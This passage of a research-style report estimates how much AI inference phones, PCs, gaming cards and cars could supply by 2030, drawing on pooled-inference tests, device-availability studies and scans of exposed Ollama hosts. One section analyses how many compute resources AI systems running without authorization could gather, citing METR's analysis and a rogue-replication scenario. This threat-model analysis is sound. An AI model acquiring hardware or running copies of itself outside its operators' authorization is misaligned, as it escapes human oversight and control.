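Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Cascadia*, ran Inkling on eleven Intel PCs with 64 GB of memory each, linked by ordinary gigabit Ethernet. (Venkatachalam works at Intel.) Each PC held six of the model's layers. With 88 streams, the PCs generated 60 tokens a second in total, the output of about seven people by the thinking-speed measure, but each stream produced only about 0.7 tokens a second.

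The PCs averaged 5.7 tokens a second when they handled twelve requests one at a time with speculative decoding. Repeating the same prompts raised the average to 10.2, partly because the software had stored phrases from earlier answers and could guess them again. The first figure is the better estimate of speed on new prompts, though that run also had some earlier history to draw on.

Memory speed probably limited the PCs more than the network did. By the researchers' count, each token requires reading about 27 GB of weights. If a PC's memory delivers 150 GB a second, this takes 0.18 seconds, which limits a single stream to 5.5 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Sending the list of numbers from one PC to the next takes a fraction of a millisecond.

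Pooling also helps with long texts. The PCs had enough memory for a cache of 512,000 tokens per stream. In all 19 measured answers, the model found a code hidden in prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, though it wrote more slowly with longer texts.

Within-layer splitting becomes practical when the links are fast enough. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) describes a test of four Mac Studios that Apple lent to the author, a hardware reviewer, in December 2025. The machines ran software from Exo Labs, a company that helps people run AI on their own machines. Together they had 1.5 TB of memory and cost nearly $40,000. Thunderbolt 5 cables linked them at 50 to 60 gigabits a second. A new feature, remote direct memory access (RDMA), let each Mac reach the others' memory without going through the usual network software, which cut the delay per exchange from 300 microseconds to under 50.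 For a model that needs 132 exchanges per token, the total delay per token falls from about 40 milliseconds to less than 7.

With Exo's software, inference got faster as Geerling added Macs. AppleInsider reports that DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, ran at 21.1 tokens a second on one Mac, 27.8 on two and 32.5 on four, so four Macs were about one and a half times as fast as one. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, was too big for any one of the Macs and ran at 28.3 tokens a second on all four. Geerling also tried llama.cpp, which splits models by layers, and found that a smaller model slowed down as he added Macs. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that Kimi K2 ran at 25 tokens a second with the new feature and 5 without it.

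Exo Labs has also split the work by phase. In *Import AI 432*, Clark reports a test in which an Nvidia DGX Spark processed the prompt and a Mac Studio generated the answer. The Spark has about four times the Mac's arithmetic speed, while the Mac has three times the Spark's memory bandwidth (819 GB a second against 273, according to Willison). As the Spark finished each layer, it sent that layer's cache to the Mac over 10-gigabit Ethernet. Running Llama 3.1 8B with an 8,192-token prompt, the pair took 1.47 seconds to process the prompt and 0.85 seconds to generate 32 tokens, making it 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone.

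This arrangement saves time but not memory, because both machines need the whole model. It would also be too slow over most home connections. The cache for that prompt is about 1 GB, which would take seven minutes to upload at 20 megabits a second.

| Test | Model | Devices | Link | Streams | Tokens a second per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 GPUs on two continents | internet, 100–1,000 Mbps | 1 | 0.83 |
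| Borzunov and colleagues | BLOOM, 176 billion | 10 RTX 3090s | 100 Mbps, 100 ms round trip (simulated) | 10 | 0.34 |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 RTX 5090s | 20 Mbps (simulated) | 32 | 2.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 GPUs in the US and Canada | internet, 280–643 Mbps | 32 | 3.4 |
| Berenbaum and colleagues | Inkling, 975 billion | 11 PCs | Ethernet, 1 Gbps | 1 | 5.7 |
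| Berenbaum and colleagues | Inkling, 975 billion | 11 PCs | Ethernet, 1 Gbps | 88 | 0.7 |
| Geerling | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 4 Mac Studios | Thunderbolt 5, 50–60 Gbps | 1 | 28 |
| Clark | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | DGX Spark and Mac Studio | Ethernet, 10 Gbps | 1 | 38 |

Ordinary households are more likely to have a mix of weaker machines. *Prima.cpp* (2025) describes software for such homes, tested on four devices, including a phone, that had 37 GiB of memory in total. Wi-Fi linked them at 320 to 610 megabits a second with delays of 3 to 7 milliseconds, so passing data around all four would add only about 20 milliseconds per token. Memory was a bigger problem, because the four devices together could not hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

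### Devices that drop out

A chain stops when any device in it disconnects, and long chains lose devices often. If a phone stays available for two hours on average before its owner unplugs it or leaves the house, a chain of 131 phones loses one about every 55 seconds, or every eight tokens at 7 seconds per token.

The lost phone also held part of the cache. Petals handles this by having the user's computer keep a copy of everything it sent to each stage of the chain. When a server fails, the computer finds another server with the same layers and sends it the stored data so the new server can rebuild the cache.

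Borzunov and colleagues tested this method in their system, Petals, on a 7-billion-parameter model split into four stages, with 1,024 tokens of text. When one transfer in a thousand failed, Petals slowed from 10.7 tokens a second to 7.8, while a system that started over after each failure slowed from 15.5 to 0.5. When one in a hundred failed, Petals ran at 2.2 tokens a second, and the other system didn't finish within an hour.

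Recovery is much harder for the phones. After 10,000 tokens, the stored data for one stage of a model with Inkling's dimensions is about 123 MB, which takes 49 seconds to send at 20 megabits a second. By then another phone is about to drop out, so the chain would spend most of its time recovering. The replacement phone also needs to have the right layers already, because downloading 4 GB of weights at 100 megabits a second takes over five minutes.

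Spare copies make the chain much more reliable but require more memory. If each phone is online 99% of the time, the chance that all 131 are online at once is 0.99<sup>131</sup>, or 27%. With two phones for every stage, the chance that every stage has at least one phone online is about 99%, but the chain needs 262 phones. This assumes that phones drop out independently, but many owners in the same time zone unplug their phones at about the same time every morning.

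When a device joins, Parallax assigns it the layers that most need support. If a device leaves and some layers no longer have a host, Parallax plans the placement of all the layers again. This planning takes under 10 milliseconds for 256 GPUs, but moving the weights takes far longer.

### Upload speeds and data limits

Chen and colleagues put home connections at 20 to 500 megabits a second. One token's 12 KB crosses a 20-megabit uplink in about 5 milliseconds, so for a single stream, network delay matters more than bandwidth. With many streams or long prompts, the uplink becomes the limit, because it can carry only about 200 tokens a second, including all the tokens the model reads and writes across all requests. An agent that reads 10,000 tokens of web pages would occupy the whole chain for about 50 seconds.

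In practice, only phones on Wi-Fi could take part, because mobile data plans rule out heavier use. Each token uses about 25 KB of a phone's data, half received and half sent. A chain of phones generating 19 tokens a second around the clock would use about 40 GB a day on each phone, so a 20 GB monthly allowance would last about half a day. Just downloading a phone's share of the weights would use a fifth of that allowance.

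### Checking the results

A device can also stay online but return wrong results, because of a fault or because its owner has tampered with it. One such device spoils every token that passes through the chain. If 1% of phones did this, a chain of 131 phones would have a 73% chance of containing at least one.

In Petals, a server can send its results to both the user's computer and the next server. Those two machines then compare checksums (short codes computed from the data) to detect whether they received different data. The check doesn't catch a server that sends the same wrong answer to both.

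The simplest way to catch wrong answers is to have two devices run the same layers and compare the results, which doubles the hardware needed. The comparison must allow for small differences, because different chips round numbers differently. Spot checks take less computation. If the user's computer rechecks one step in a hundred, it will take about 100 tokens on average to catch a device that is always wrong. It is less likely to catch a device that is only rarely wrong, and it has to discard all tokens generated after the first error.

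### Is a pooled model a capable instance?

Pooling devices arguably already makes frontier-size models possible outside data centers. Inkling and Kimi K2 Thinking are close in size to the largest open-weight models, and both ran on machines anyone can buy. But pooled models may be too slow to count as capable instances. In the internet tests, no stream exceeded 4 tokens a second, and the only model with more than 100 billion parameters stayed below 1.

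GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on METR's one-hour tasks. Generating that many would take the four Macs 1 to 10 hours, the eleven PCs 5 hours to 2 days, and the 131 phones 8 days to 11 weeks.

The optimistic reading therefore holds for a few powerful machines in one room, and the pessimistic reading holds for phones. The Macs generate text fast enough to run a capable instance if the model is good enough, though Geerling found the new software unstable and could link no more than four machines. But few people own $40,000 worth of Macs or eleven PCs with 64 GB each. Offices have many PCs on wired networks, but most have less memory. With 7.5 GB available for weights on each, about 73 ordinary 16 GB laptops would be needed to hold Inkling, and together they would generate a single stream at about 4 tokens a second.

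Gaming PCs are the strongest candidates for pooling over the internet. Allowing for scale factors and cache, about 25 cards with 32 GB each could hold Mistral Large 4. If they were all in one region, 10 milliseconds apart, a trip through all of them would take about a quarter of a second, and the chain would generate nearly 4 tokens a second. Speculative decoding, with four tokens accepted per trip, could raise that to about 13. That would be above human speed, but it assumes that speculation works as well over home connections as the formula predicts and that none of the 25 owners interrupts the chain by starting a game.

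### Useful work for slow streams

Slow streams suit work that divides into many separate pieces with no deadline. Chen and colleagues mention processing large sets of documents, writing reports and captioning photos. With 131 requests in the chain, the phones could write more than 5,000 summaries a day, each 300 tokens long, if the documents were short, although each summary would take over half an hour. A smaller model on each phone would produce far more summaries, so the chain is worth using only where the smaller model isn't good enough.

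A slow chain of devices reads much faster than it writes, because the tokens of a prompt can follow one another through the devices without each waiting for the previous one to finish. This suits tasks in which the model reads a lot and writes little, such as checking other models' work or choosing from a list. DroidPrefill, the phone agent described earlier, reads about 1,800 tokens per step and often needs to write only one letter. The 131 phones could finish such a step in perhaps half a minute. They would need nearly half an hour for a step by an ordinary agent, which writes 249 tokens.

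A large model could also plan while small models on single devices do the work. The phones take about six minutes to generate a 50-token instruction, which is tolerable if the small models need hours to carry it out. This fails when the small models often get stuck and need new instructions, as phone-size models do on most tasks with many steps.

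## Who controls the devices and how much of their time is available

Running AI on other people's phones and PCs requires the owners' consent, an operating system that allows long background work, and hours when the devices are free. On a given day, Google could complete a short task on about a quarter of phones while they were idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. Volunteers have lent well under 1% of the world's PCs, even to popular causes, and payment may once have attracted up to a tenth of the world's graphics cards. The companies that write the operating systems could reach far more devices if they chose to and their customers tolerated it.

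### Owners, operating systems and makers

Owners decide whether to install an AI program, but the operating system limits how long it can run. Android and iOS pause most apps soon after the owner switches to another and allow only short periods of background work. A scheduled job on Android can normally run for about ten minutes. Mayfly, Google's system for gathering statistics from hundreds of millions of phones, ends all its work after one minute to avoid draining the battery (*Mayfly*, 2024).

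A cool phone that generates 13 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model would produce about 800 tokens in one minute and 8,000 in ten. Generating the 100,000 or more tokens that GPT-5 typically used on METR's one-hour tasks would take at least 13 ten-minute periods. At the start of each period after the first, the phone would also have to reload its cache or reprocess the earlier text.

Apple, Google and Microsoft could exempt their own models from such limits, or start a model on every recent device with an update. Phone brands such as Samsung have similar control over their versions of Android, and employers control many work PCs. But a phone maker has little reason to let strangers run models on its customers' devices, because hot phones and worn batteries would reduce its sales.

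According to *Applied Federated Learning* (2022), a simple change to a mobile app can take hours, weeks or months to reach enough phones to be useful, and some people rarely update their apps. The developers also kept some eligible phones out of their computing tasks, because people may delete an app that slows their phone.

### How often phones are free

The best figures on device availability come from federated learning, a way of training one shared model on many people's phones. Each phone trains briefly on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), the phone should usually be idle, charging or well charged, and on an unmetered network. Running a language model for someone else would require much the same conditions.

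Google measured how many phones completed a task under such conditions. The percentages below are shares of the phones on which the feature was active.

| Country | Idle, charging and on Wi-Fi: in a day | In a week | Idle only: in a day | In a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.8% | 49.4% | 44.2% | 76.4% |
| United States | 22.7% | 48.3% | 42.0% | 74.9% |
| Finland | 17.6% | 40.6% | 48.6% | 82.1% |
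| India | 6.5% | 19.8% | 28.2% | 63.9% |

These figures count phones that contributed at least once, so they don't show how many hours the phones were free. They also understate how many phones met the conditions, because the early software failed to use some that did. Later versions raised the weekly share for the lighter conditions from 76% to 93%.

*Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) describes a week of logs from a popular keyboard app on 136,000 phones, which show when each phone was charging, locked or connected to a network. Behfar and Mortier (2026) used records of 1,000 of these phones in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*. They found that 213 were charging and on Wi-Fi less than 5% of the time, and over 60% less than half the time.

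If the phones were spread evenly within those ranges, the average would be about 40%, or nearly ten hours a day. That is probably too high, because it includes time when the owner was using the phone. Each phone's percentage also covers only the period between the first and last times it qualified, which inflates the figure for phones that qualified on just one evening.

*Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) analyzed the same logs and found that up to 70% of the periods when a phone was charging and connected lasted less than ten minutes. Most of the available hours probably come from the small number of overnight charges.

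Device availability rises and falls every day. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes how Google trained its keyboard's suggestions on phones set to North American English. Training went much faster at night in North America. During the day, many of the available phones were in or near India, where it was evening.

*FLINT* (Wang, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar swing among users of one of LinkedIn's mobile apps. At the daily low, the number of available phones fell to 15% of the weekly peak. LinkedIn did not require phones to be charging, but only 34% had a battery level of at least 80%, and only 22% also were on Wi-Fi and had a recent operating system. A network of phones in one country could lose most of its capacity every morning, but spreading the phones across many time zones would make the supply steadier.

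Six hours a day, or 25% of the time, is a reasonable middle estimate for a phone whose owner has agreed to take part. A warm phone generates 8 tokens a second, so it would produce about 170,000 tokens in six hours, fewer than the 240,000 that Epoch equates with one person's working day.

### PCs and graphics cards

Comparable measurements for PCs are scarce. A desktop is always plugged in, but many owners switch it off or let it sleep. If a home PC is awake for eight hours a day and its owner uses it for five, it is free for three hours, or 13% of the day. If the owner left it on all the time, it would be free for 19 hours, or 79%. The time available on PCs therefore depends more on whether owners are willing to leave them on than on how long they leave them on now.

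A gaming PC's graphics card is also available while the owner writes email or browses the web. The computers in parked cars are available for even longer, though there are far fewer of them.

### How many owners have taken part

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, is the best-known project that runs on volunteers' devices. Its membership surged early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it began studying the virus. AnandTech (2020) reported that on 25 March 2020 the project had 4.63 million CPU cores and nearly 430,000 GPUs, with a combined speed ten times that of Summit, then a leading supercomputer. The count included every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, so fewer were running at any one time. Participation later fell well below its peak.

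World Community Grid, which IBM launched in 2004, runs medical and environmental research on volunteers' devices. According to World Community Grid's *By project* (2026), 819,837 members had contributed using 7.7 million devices by February 2026. That is an average of more than nine devices per member, so a small group of enthusiasts supplied most of the machines. Many of the devices must have left the project years ago.

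Payment has attracted more hardware. Until September 2022, people could earn cryptocurrency by running calculations for the Ethereum network on graphics cards. At its peak, the network did about a quadrillion of these calculations a second. A good card could do about 50 million, which implies about 20 million cards. Many of the cards were in warehouses, and specialized machines did part of the work, so the share of home cards was lower than the table suggests.

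| Precedent | Devices | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, GPUs, March 2020 | 430,000 | 200 million graphics cards | 0.2% |
| World Community Grid, all devices since 2004 | 7.7 million | 1.5 billion PCs | 0.5% |
| Ethereum at its peak | up to 20 million | 200 million graphics cards | up to 10% |
| Google's Mayfly | hundreds of millions | 4.5 billion phones | at least 4% |

The comparisons use rough totals for devices in use this decade, although some of the precedents are older. Mayfly reached so many phones because Google built it into software already installed on them and put very little load on each one. A typical query used less than 0.035% of a phone's battery charge, while continuous text generation would drain the battery in three or four hours.

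Companies such as Salad pay gamers for the use of their graphics cards. In a similar scheme, a phone working eight hours a night would earn its owner less than $5 a year after electricity costs. At the earlier rate of $2 for an hour of an H100's work, a phone running an 8-billion-parameter model does about a quarter of a cent's worth of work an hour. An RTX 5090 running 50 streams would do nearly $1 worth of work an hour and use about 9 cents' worth of electricity. Owners of gaming PCs would therefore probably join a paid network long before phone owners did, although these figures assume constant demand and leave out the network's share.

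### Models already running on exposed machines

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own hardware. Some owners leave it open to the internet, by choice or by mistake, so researchers can count these machines from outside. In *Silent Brothers*, the security research group SentinelLABS describes a scan it ran with Censys, a company that maps the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 of these machines in 130 countries.

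Most of the hosts were not open all the time. Of all the hosts, 36% appeared only once in the scan, while about 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for most of the observations. A smaller group of 5,000 capable hosts was online 87% of the time on average.

A daily count gives a better idea of how much is available at once. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned the internet almost every day for the year to February 2026. It found 152,137 addresses in total but only about 13,000 on an average day. Half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 10.3% on at least 90. The daily number grew by 53% over the year, to about 16,000.

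The two scans found similar geographic distributions. Roughly 30% of the hosts SentinelLABS found were in China and 20% in the United States, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. Xu and colleagues found 29% and 22%, giving more weight to addresses that stayed open longer.

The two studies' estimates differ more on how many of the machines are in homes. SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When it grouped the same hosts into broader categories, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. Xu and colleagues could classify 43% of their addresses by name. Of these, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and 22% to home internet and telecom providers.

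Machines that stay online are even less likely to be in homes. Only 1.1% of the addresses that Xu and colleagues saw on more than 180 days were clearly residential. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, one of the researchers behind the SentinelLABS scan, notes in Computer Weekly's *The silent substrate* that smaller cloud providers have the largest share, 32.8%, of the hosts running a model. However, home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so a home PC that runs all year can look like several short-lived machines.

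Applying the 22% and 56% shares to the daily average gives roughly 3,000 to 7,000 exposed machines on home or telecom connections at any one time, a tiny fraction of the world's PCs.

Most of the models are small. SentinelLABS found that models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size group, present on 26% of hosts, with smaller models close behind. The most common single model in the yearlong scan had only 135 million parameters, and by January 2026 about 6,400 addresses a day listed it, roughly 40% of the total. Nearly half of the hosts SentinelLABS found had models that could use tools to do things like run code or operate other software, but models of these sizes still struggle with long tasks.

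If 13,000 exposed machines each ran an 8-billion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second, the single-stream speed calculated earlier for a gaming laptop, they would match the output of about 53 H100s. Running several streams on each machine would raise that number, but their capacity would still be negligible compared with that of the data centers.

No company can update these machines or switch them off centrally, and their owners seldom maintain them. Xu and colleagues followed addresses whose software predated one of five security fixes. For each fix, fewer than 3% of the addresses had a newer version by the end of the study. The software in use still became newer on average, mostly because machines with later versions replaced old ones that disappeared.

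### What the scans cannot see

Home routers normally block connections from outside, so a scan misses most people who run models at home. Xu and colleagues also could not detect machines that were behind firewalls or passwords, used the newer IPv6 address system, or had nonstandard settings. Both scans covered only Ollama, so they missed models running in other programs and models built into phones. Bernadett-Shapiro therefore describes the count of 175,000 hosts as a minimum.

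The scans give a minimum count of the machines running open-weight models, but little information about the capacity available outside data centers. Many of the hosts are rented cloud servers, and the scans didn't measure how much memory each one had or how much of it the owner was using.

### AI systems running without authorization

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of whether AI systems running without authorization could obtain enough computing power to form a large population. It found no decisive barrier, but its authors disagreed about whether such a population could reach 10,000 H100-equivalents.

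That would be about 0.02% of the capacity that chip makers will have sold for data centers by the end of 2026, but it could still run many copies of a large model. A group of 100 H100s has 8 TB of memory, enough for the 5 TB model in Dean's example and 120 of its 25 GB caches, so 10,000 H100s could run about 12,000 copies. With fast links between the chips, each copy could write up to about 40 tokens a second.

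One reply to METR is that the weights of frontier models would not fit on ordinary machines. The 5 TB model would fill the memory of more than 150 graphics cards with 32 GB each, not counting any cache, and running it across that many cards over home connections would be very slow. Consumer hardware could therefore supply as much arithmetic as 10,000 H100s and still be unable to run the models that people worry about most. At the 100 TOPS assumed earlier for an average card, the GPUs in Folding@home's surge would have matched the arithmetic of about 22,000 H100s, but hardly any of those GPUs could have held even a 30-billion-parameter model.

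Critics also expect access to chips to tighten, because a larger population would be easier to notice and would give governments and cloud companies more reason to restrict who can rent or buy advanced chips. People who agree with METR can reply that 10,000 H100-equivalents is such a small share of the total that controls could stop most unauthorized use and still miss that much. Both could be right, since a population could be hard to eliminate and still have far too few chips to compete with a large AI company.

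The largest published numbers come from *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario Alvin Ånestrand wrote in May 2025. It describes about 100,000 unauthorized AI instances by November 2026, roughly a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. November 2026 has passed, and nobody appears to have reported a population near 100,000.

Even 100,000 instances of one of the largest open-weight models would need a lot of hardware. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits and about 23 caches of 5 GB, one per instance. At that rate, 100,000 instances would need about 35,000 H100s, more than three times the level METR's authors disagreed about.

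Smaller models would weaken both objections. If a single gaming card could run a model that works for hours unaided, 10,000 cards could run at least 10,000 instances, and limits on new chips would not affect cards that people already own. Whoever ran the instances would still need access to those cards, and the largest volunteer projects got access from only a fraction of 1% of owners.

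## How many capable instances devices could add by 2030

If every owner took part, the phones, PCs and cars in use in 2030 could run about 3 billion instances of a phone-size model at human thinking speed, about 110 million of a desktop-size model, or about 300,000 of a frontier-size model. Data centers could run more than 100 times as many instances of each. The devices matter most if models keep shrinking until a 16 GB machine can run one as capable as the best models of 2026, and hardly at all if capable work still needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

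Each count is the total tokens per second divided by 8.3, the rate that matches human thinking speed. The ranges are wide because many of the inputs are assumptions.

### Devices in use in 2030

People bought about 1.27 billion phones in 2025, when 4.5 billion were in use, so a phone lasted about three and a half years. If sales fall to 953 million in 2027, as IDC expects, and then recover to 1.1 billion by 2030, they will average about 1.03 billion a year. Phones would then have to last 4.4 years to keep 4.5 billion in use, which is plausible because IDC expects people to keep their phones longer as prices rise. If phones still lasted three and a half years, about 3.6 billion would be in use.

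Losing sales of phones under $100 would have little effect on AI capacity, because those phones have too little memory for a useful model. IDC reports that their sales fell almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. For 2026 as a whole, IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall only 1.3%, compared with 24.3% for Android.

IDC expects 227 million PC sales in 2027. If sales then average 240 million a year and a PC lasts six years, about 1.4 billion will be in use in 2030. About 200 million of those could have a graphics card or large unified memory, the same number assumed for today.

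The number of cars is the least certain. About 19 million now have a suitable driving computer. If Tesla adds 7 million and other makers add 14 million by 2030, the total will be 40 million. Reaching 100 million would take about 20 million suitable new cars a year.

### Data-center computing power in 2030

Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's findings, gives a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. Starting from the 53 million H100-equivalents extrapolated earlier for the end of 2026, four more years at 3.3-fold would give:

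53 million × 3.3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 6.3 billion H100-equivalents

This is very unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies' capital spending will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate of improvement, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to sustain the trend, reaching about $40 trillion in 2030. Growth has already slowed to 2.6-fold over the past year.

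Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would reach about 1.5 billion H100-equivalents in 2030. The study lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power as the most credible causes of a slowdown. Growth could speed up if AI automated much of its own research.

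Dean forecasts a total of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, with 60 million of them produced that year. After 2027, he expects limited wafer production to slow the growth of chip output from 65% a year to about 25%. If each chip keeps improving by 35% a year, the total reaches about 660 million in 2030. The total reaches 200 million in the low case, which assumes that chip makers keep selling about 9 million a quarter, the pace extrapolated for the third quarter of 2026.

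The table also shows how much power these chips would need, assuming 0.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling. Dean projects 0.55 kilowatts in 2027, which would fall to about 0.3 by 2030 if efficiency keeps improving by about 20% a year.

| Case | H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Low: sales stop growing | 200 million | 60 GW |
| Middle: Dean's forecast, extended | 660 million | 200 GW |
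| High: 2.3-fold growth a year | 1.5 billion | 450 GW |
| Trend since 2022: 3.3-fold growth a year | 6.3 billion | 1,900 GW |

The last row would need more power than all US power stations can supply, which is about 1,350 GW by Dean's figures. Even the middle case may be too high. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes a forecast by Epoch and EPRI, the power industry's research institute, that AI in the United States could use more than 50 GW by 2030. If the country has five sixths of the world total, as Dean assumes for 2027, that implies a little over 60 GW worldwide, close to the low case.

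### How many tokens data centers could write

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up about 40% of all AI computing power. Epoch assumes the chips run in racks of 72 and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

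Suppose B users share a rack and each sends 8,000 tokens to read and receives 1,000 in reply. The time to serve them all is:

time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The first term is the time for arithmetic. The second is the time to move data from memory, and most of the 869 milliseconds goes to reading 500 GB of weights 1,000 times. A rack can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. Up to about 870 users, moving data is slower, and each added user adds little time. Beyond that, arithmetic is slower, and more users don't increase the rack's total output. With 25,000 tokens to read, a rack reaches that point at only 130 users.

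Epoch then allowed for speculative decoding and checked the calculation against 111 real test runs. Chips in those tests reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. With these corrections, all the Blackwell chips together could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 tokens and 500 million for 128,000 tokens.

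The middle figure suits AI agents best, since Epoch AI cites evidence that coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request on average. The chips amount to about 8 million H100-equivalents, so each generates about 750 tokens a second. Epoch's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives figures that work out to about 460 for GPT-5, so 750 is reasonable but perhaps a little high.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If half of all AI chips run models for users in 2030, 330 million H100-equivalents would be available for inference in the middle case. With a model like Kimi K2.6, they could generate about 250 billion tokens a second, equivalent to 30 billion instances running at human thinking speed.

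### Phone-size models on devices

The first calculation uses a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 4.5 GB including its scale factors. Each stream of text is 2,000 tokens long. The table shows middle values, with low and high values in brackets.

| Device | In use in 2030 | Enough memory | Time available | Tokens a second per device | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 4.5 billion (3.6–5 billion) | 40% (25–60%) | 25% (10–40%) | 8 (5–15) | 3.6 billion |
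| Laptops and ordinary desktops | 1.2 billion (1–1.4 billion) | 60% (40–80%) | 20% (10–50%) | 20 (10–50) | 2.9 billion |
| PCs with a graphics card or large unified memory | 200 million (150–300 million) | 80% (70–90%) | 25% (10–50%) | 300 (60–1,000) | 12 billion |
| Cars | 40 million (25–100 million) | 90% (80–100%) | 40% (20–60%) | 500 (50–1,000) | 7.2 billion |
| Total | | | | | 26 billion |

The total is about 3.1 billion instances. It ranges from 200 million with every input at its low value to 29 billion with every input at its high value, but the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

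Phones supply only 14% of the total, because each one runs a single stream slowly. Graphics cards and cars outperform phones mostly because they can batch, or run several streams at once. A common 8 GB card that reads 300 GB a second has room for the model and nine streams. Each step reads 6.8 GB and produces one token per stream, so the card could generate up to about 400 tokens a second in total, though the table assumes 300.

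These 3.1 billion instances would suit short tasks like summarizing documents or writing messages, but a phone-size model is unlikely to be capable in the sense used here.

### Desktop-size models on devices

The second calculation uses the same number of devices and available time as before, but a model like Gemma 4 31B, which takes up 17.4 GB, with 10,000 tokens of text in each stream. Almost no phone could hold this model.

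| Device | Enough memory | Tokens a second per device | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops and ordinary desktops | 20% (10–35%) | 6 (4–10) | 290 million |
| PCs with a graphics card or large unified memory | 10% (5–25%) | 100 (50–300) | 500 million |
| Cars | 70% (50–90%) | 10 (8–20) | 110 million |
| Total | | | 900 million |

Devices could add about 110 million capable instances by 2030, with a range from 12 million to 1.8 billion. But an ordinary laptop would run the model at less than human thinking speed, and without laptops the count falls to about 74 million.

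A mixture-of-experts model such as Gemma 4 26B would suit laptops better. It uses only 4 billion parameters per token, so a laptop with 32 GB of memory might run it at 30 tokens a second. Laptops alone would then provide over 170 million instances. The model scores somewhat lower than the 31B version.

### Frontier-size models on devices

Only two kinds of consumer hardware could plausibly run a trillion-parameter model at human speed, and the estimates of how many instances each could add are guesses. One kind is a small cluster of expensive machines, like the four Mac Studios that ran Kimi K2 Thinking at 28 tokens a second. If 100,000 such clusters exist in 2030 and each is free half the time, they could provide about 170,000 instances.

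The other is the chain of about 25 gaming PCs described earlier, which might generate 13 tokens a second if speculative decoding works well. If 10 million cards with 32 GB exist and a quarter are available, they could form 100,000 chains, or about 160,000 instances. Running 25 requests through each chain at once would raise total output about eightfold, but each request would then run at half of human speed.

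The total is about 330,000 instances. It could be as low as 17,000 if there are only 10,000 clusters and the chains don't work, or as high as 4 million if there are a million clusters, more graphics cards, and a quarter of those cards have 32 GB. For comparison, *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the developer of GPT-4 could have run about 300,000 copies of it at once, each writing 10 words a second. Together, those copies would produce about 4 million tokens a second, more than the 2.7 million that all this consumer hardware could produce in the middle case.

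### Devices and data centers compared

The table compares the middle cases. Each row assumes that all the hardware runs only that row's model, so the rows can't be added. An H100 can generate up to about 11,000 tokens a second with the phone-size model and about 1,000 with the desktop-size one.

| Model | Tokens a second on devices | Instances on devices | Tokens a second in data centers | Instances in data centers | Devices relative to data centers |
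|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-size (8 billion parameters) | 26 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.6 trillion | 440 billion | 0.7% |
| Desktop-size (31 billion) | 900 million | 110 million | 330 billion | 40 billion | 0.3% |
| Frontier-size (1 trillion) | 2.7 million | 330,000 | 250 billion | 30 billion | 0.001% |

The first two data-center figures are calculated upper limits, so they overstate data-center output. If an H100 achieved only 30% of its memory bandwidth, as the chips in Epoch's calibration did, devices' output from phone-size models would be about 2.4% of data centers' output instead of 0.7%. This correction is probably too large, because Epoch's 30% includes time spent moving data between chips, and a small model needs only one chip.

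Even under the assumptions most favorable to devices, with every device input at its high value and data centers in the low case, devices running the phone-size model could generate only 22% as many tokens as data centers, and those running the desktop-size model only 15%. If data centers continued their trend since 2022, the middle-case figure for the phone-size model would fall below 0.1%.

These percentages are much lower than the earlier ratio of 0.6 for peak speeds because data centers will have grown several-fold by 2030 and they run all day and batch their requests.

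### Which inputs matter most

Raising the number of phones from 3.6 billion to 5 billion increases the phone-size total only from 3.0 to 3.1 billion instances. The table shows how much the middle estimate moves when one input changes.

| Input | Values | Instances on devices |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model needed | 8 billion, 31 billion or 1 trillion parameters | 3.1 billion, 110 million or 330,000 |
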